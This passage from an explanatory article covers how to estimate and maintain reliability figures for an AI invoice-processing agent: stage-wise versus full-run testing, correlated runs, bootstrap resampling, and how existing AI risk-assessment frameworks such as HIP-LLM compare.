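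For safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs, the numbers of tests can be added together instead. If three safeguards each pass 1,000 tests, and nobody has shown that they fail independently, the results support an upper limit of 0.1% on the probability that all three fail. Passing 3,000 tests of the whole system would support the same limit.

#### Repeated runs of the same batch

These sample sizes assume independent trials, but runs of the same batch tend to succeed or fail together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of one batch, then $n$ runs, with $r$ runs per batch, are worth only

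$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, running 100 batches ten times each gives 1,000 runs but only as much information as about 180 independent ones. Running 500 batches twice each gives as much information as about 670, and two runs per batch are enough to estimate $\rho$. Repetition is especially misleading for rare failures. If the agent always fails on 1% of batches, a sample of 100 batches has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and repeating those 100 any number of times won't reveal the problem.

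Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over whole tasks. For invoices, the operator draws batches at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps each batch's stage tests and full runs together. The operator then recalculates the prediction and the observed success rate for a few thousand of these samples to see how much each varies. This also accounts for both being calculated from the same easy and hard batches.

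### Is it cheaper than running the whole task?

Testing each stage separately saves little for the invoice agent. If the 12 stages together cost as much as a full run, then 100 tests of each stage cost the same as 100 full runs and, by the variance formula, give the precision of about 108. The operator saves about 8% but has to spend it on preparing start states and writing 12 acceptance tests. Full runs also include the handovers between stages. A company that can afford a few hundred full runs should do them and log the result at each stage.

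Splitting the task saves much more testing when success is rare. If the whole-task success rate is 1%, an evaluator needs 100 full runs on average to see one success. With 12 equal stages, each stage succeeds about 68% of the time, and stage tests reach the same precision as full runs with about an eighteenth of the work. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore use this method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed, for tasks that an agent almost never completes.

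Even then, the conclusion depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyze a published record in which an agent failed all ten tests at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, they can claim with 97.5% confidence, under their assumptions, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 stage attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they can make the same claim for only 10 attempts. They also assume that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from the states prepared for the tests, and stage tests can't confirm this.

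Stage tests are also useful for long tasks. If the invoice agent has to wait three days for suppliers to answer questions, the operator can skip the wait by starting the test from a saved state. Stage tests can also help with a rare failure that only one stage can cause. If only the posting stage can pay an invoice twice, and it costs \$1 to run while the whole workflow costs \$12, 3,000 tests cost \$3,000 instead of \$36,000. This works only if the start states include the mistakes from earlier stages that could lead to a double payment.

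Stage rates are also useful for deciding what to improve. If the checks caught 80% of errors instead of 60%, whole-batch success would rise from 83% to 87%. Making one of the ten stronger stages perfect would raise it only to 84%. These comparisons are more reliable than the 83% estimate itself, because a uniform loss at the handovers would lower the success rate under every option by about the same proportion.

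### What existing frameworks quantify

Several published frameworks estimate risk or reliability for AI systems, but none of those discussed here does the calculation in the invoice example.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors rate risks in bands and record their evidence for each rating, and a workbook combines the ratings into a report card. Failure rates of 17% and 27% would fall in the same tenfold band, so the company couldn't see that its check had helped. The paper also argues against calculating an AI system's failure rate from those of its parts, as engineers do for a power grid, because a neural network doesn't divide into components with known failure rates. The invoice calculation partly avoids this objection by dividing the work instead of the model. The paper's other warning, that an AI system can fail in new ways, still applies.

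Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace how an attack or disturbance spreads through a system, for instance from a corrupted loan document to a bank's customer records. They multiply the threat's frequency, reach, exploitability, severity and amplification, then divide by the effectiveness of the controls:

$$K = \frac{\text{probability of catastrophe without the controls}}{\text{probability of catastrophe with them}}$$

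The ratio $K$ is a useful way to describe a safeguard. The checks in the invoice example cut the failure rate from 27% to 17%, so their $K$ is 1.6. In the bank scenario, $K$ is 1.34 and the final score is 966,412, which has no unit. A simulation of 5,000 runs gave an average score of 954,231. Because the simulation used the same assumed parameters, the close match shows that the arithmetic is consistent but not that the parameters are realistic. Karim and colleagues describe the parameters as uncalibrated and intend the scores only for comparisons.

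HIP-LLM, introduced in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to an ordinary reliability estimate. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next $n$ tasks without a failure, given how often users bring it each kind of task. Results on one kind of task inform the estimate for related kinds. Assessors rarely have precise prior beliefs, so they enter ranges, and the resulting estimate is also a range.

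The HIP-LLM paper applies its method to four models on two coding and two reading benchmarks, then to synthetic data with a known reliability of 58.6%. With 1,900 synthetic trials, the method's estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, and the simplest baseline's error fell within HIP-LLM's range every time. The results for 19,000 trials contain a mistake. In two of the three settings, the reported median is below the entire reported 90% interval, which is impossible.

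HIP-LLM assumes separate tasks, each run in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that agent workflows violate this assumption because earlier results affect later ones, and they suggest treating a whole session as one trial. The company could then use HIP-LLM to predict whether the next 20 batches will all succeed, but not to predict the effect of a better check at one stage.

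| Framework | What it quantifies | How it has been tried out |
|---|---|---|
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | Bands of likelihood and severity for harms to society | A workbook for assessors |
| Karim and colleagues | A comparative risk score for one failure path | Simulations of two scenarios with assumed parameters |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | The chance that the next $n$ separate tasks all succeed | Four benchmarks and synthetic data |

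*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) offers mostly qualitative guidance for workflows shared between several agents. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulation and gradually increasing the harm a failure could do. The invoice agent could first process old batches, then propose entries for a clerk to approve, and only later post them itself.

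The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on what would qualify and lists validating and updating the models among the unsolved problems.

### How long does an estimate stay valid?

An estimate has no fixed lifetime. It expires when something it depends on changes, and different changes call for different amounts of new testing.

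When the model changes, the company can reuse its saved batches, start states and acceptance tests. Running the old and new versions on the same batches makes the comparison more precise, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose the two versions get the same result on 170 of 200 batches, the new one alone fails on 22, and the old one alone fails on 8. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The new version is probably worse, with a failure rate about seven percentage points higher.

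A new tool or prompt may directly affect only one or two stages, so the operator can start by testing those. Some full runs are still necessary, because a change in one stage's output can cause failures later in the workflow.

An agent's failure probability can also change when its users submit a different mix of tasks, even if the agent stays the same. If foreign-currency batches rise from 20% to 50% of the work, the invoice agent's success rate falls from 84% to 76%. The operator can calculate this without new runs if the original tests recorded results for each batch type separately. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on a harder one. Raising the share of harder questions from 10% to 90% would lower its average from 87% to 59%. The same shift would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's average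 only from 89% to 85%, because it scored 90% and 84% on the two benchmarks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend collecting usage logs, sorting the tasks by type, and updating the proportions regularly.

Monitoring real work can reveal unannounced changes, but it takes longer when failures are rare. If an agent's success rate falls from 83% to 73%, about 120 correctly graded batches give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If another agent's failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, it takes about 10,000 batches to have the same chance of detecting the change. At 100 batches a day, that would take more than three months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.
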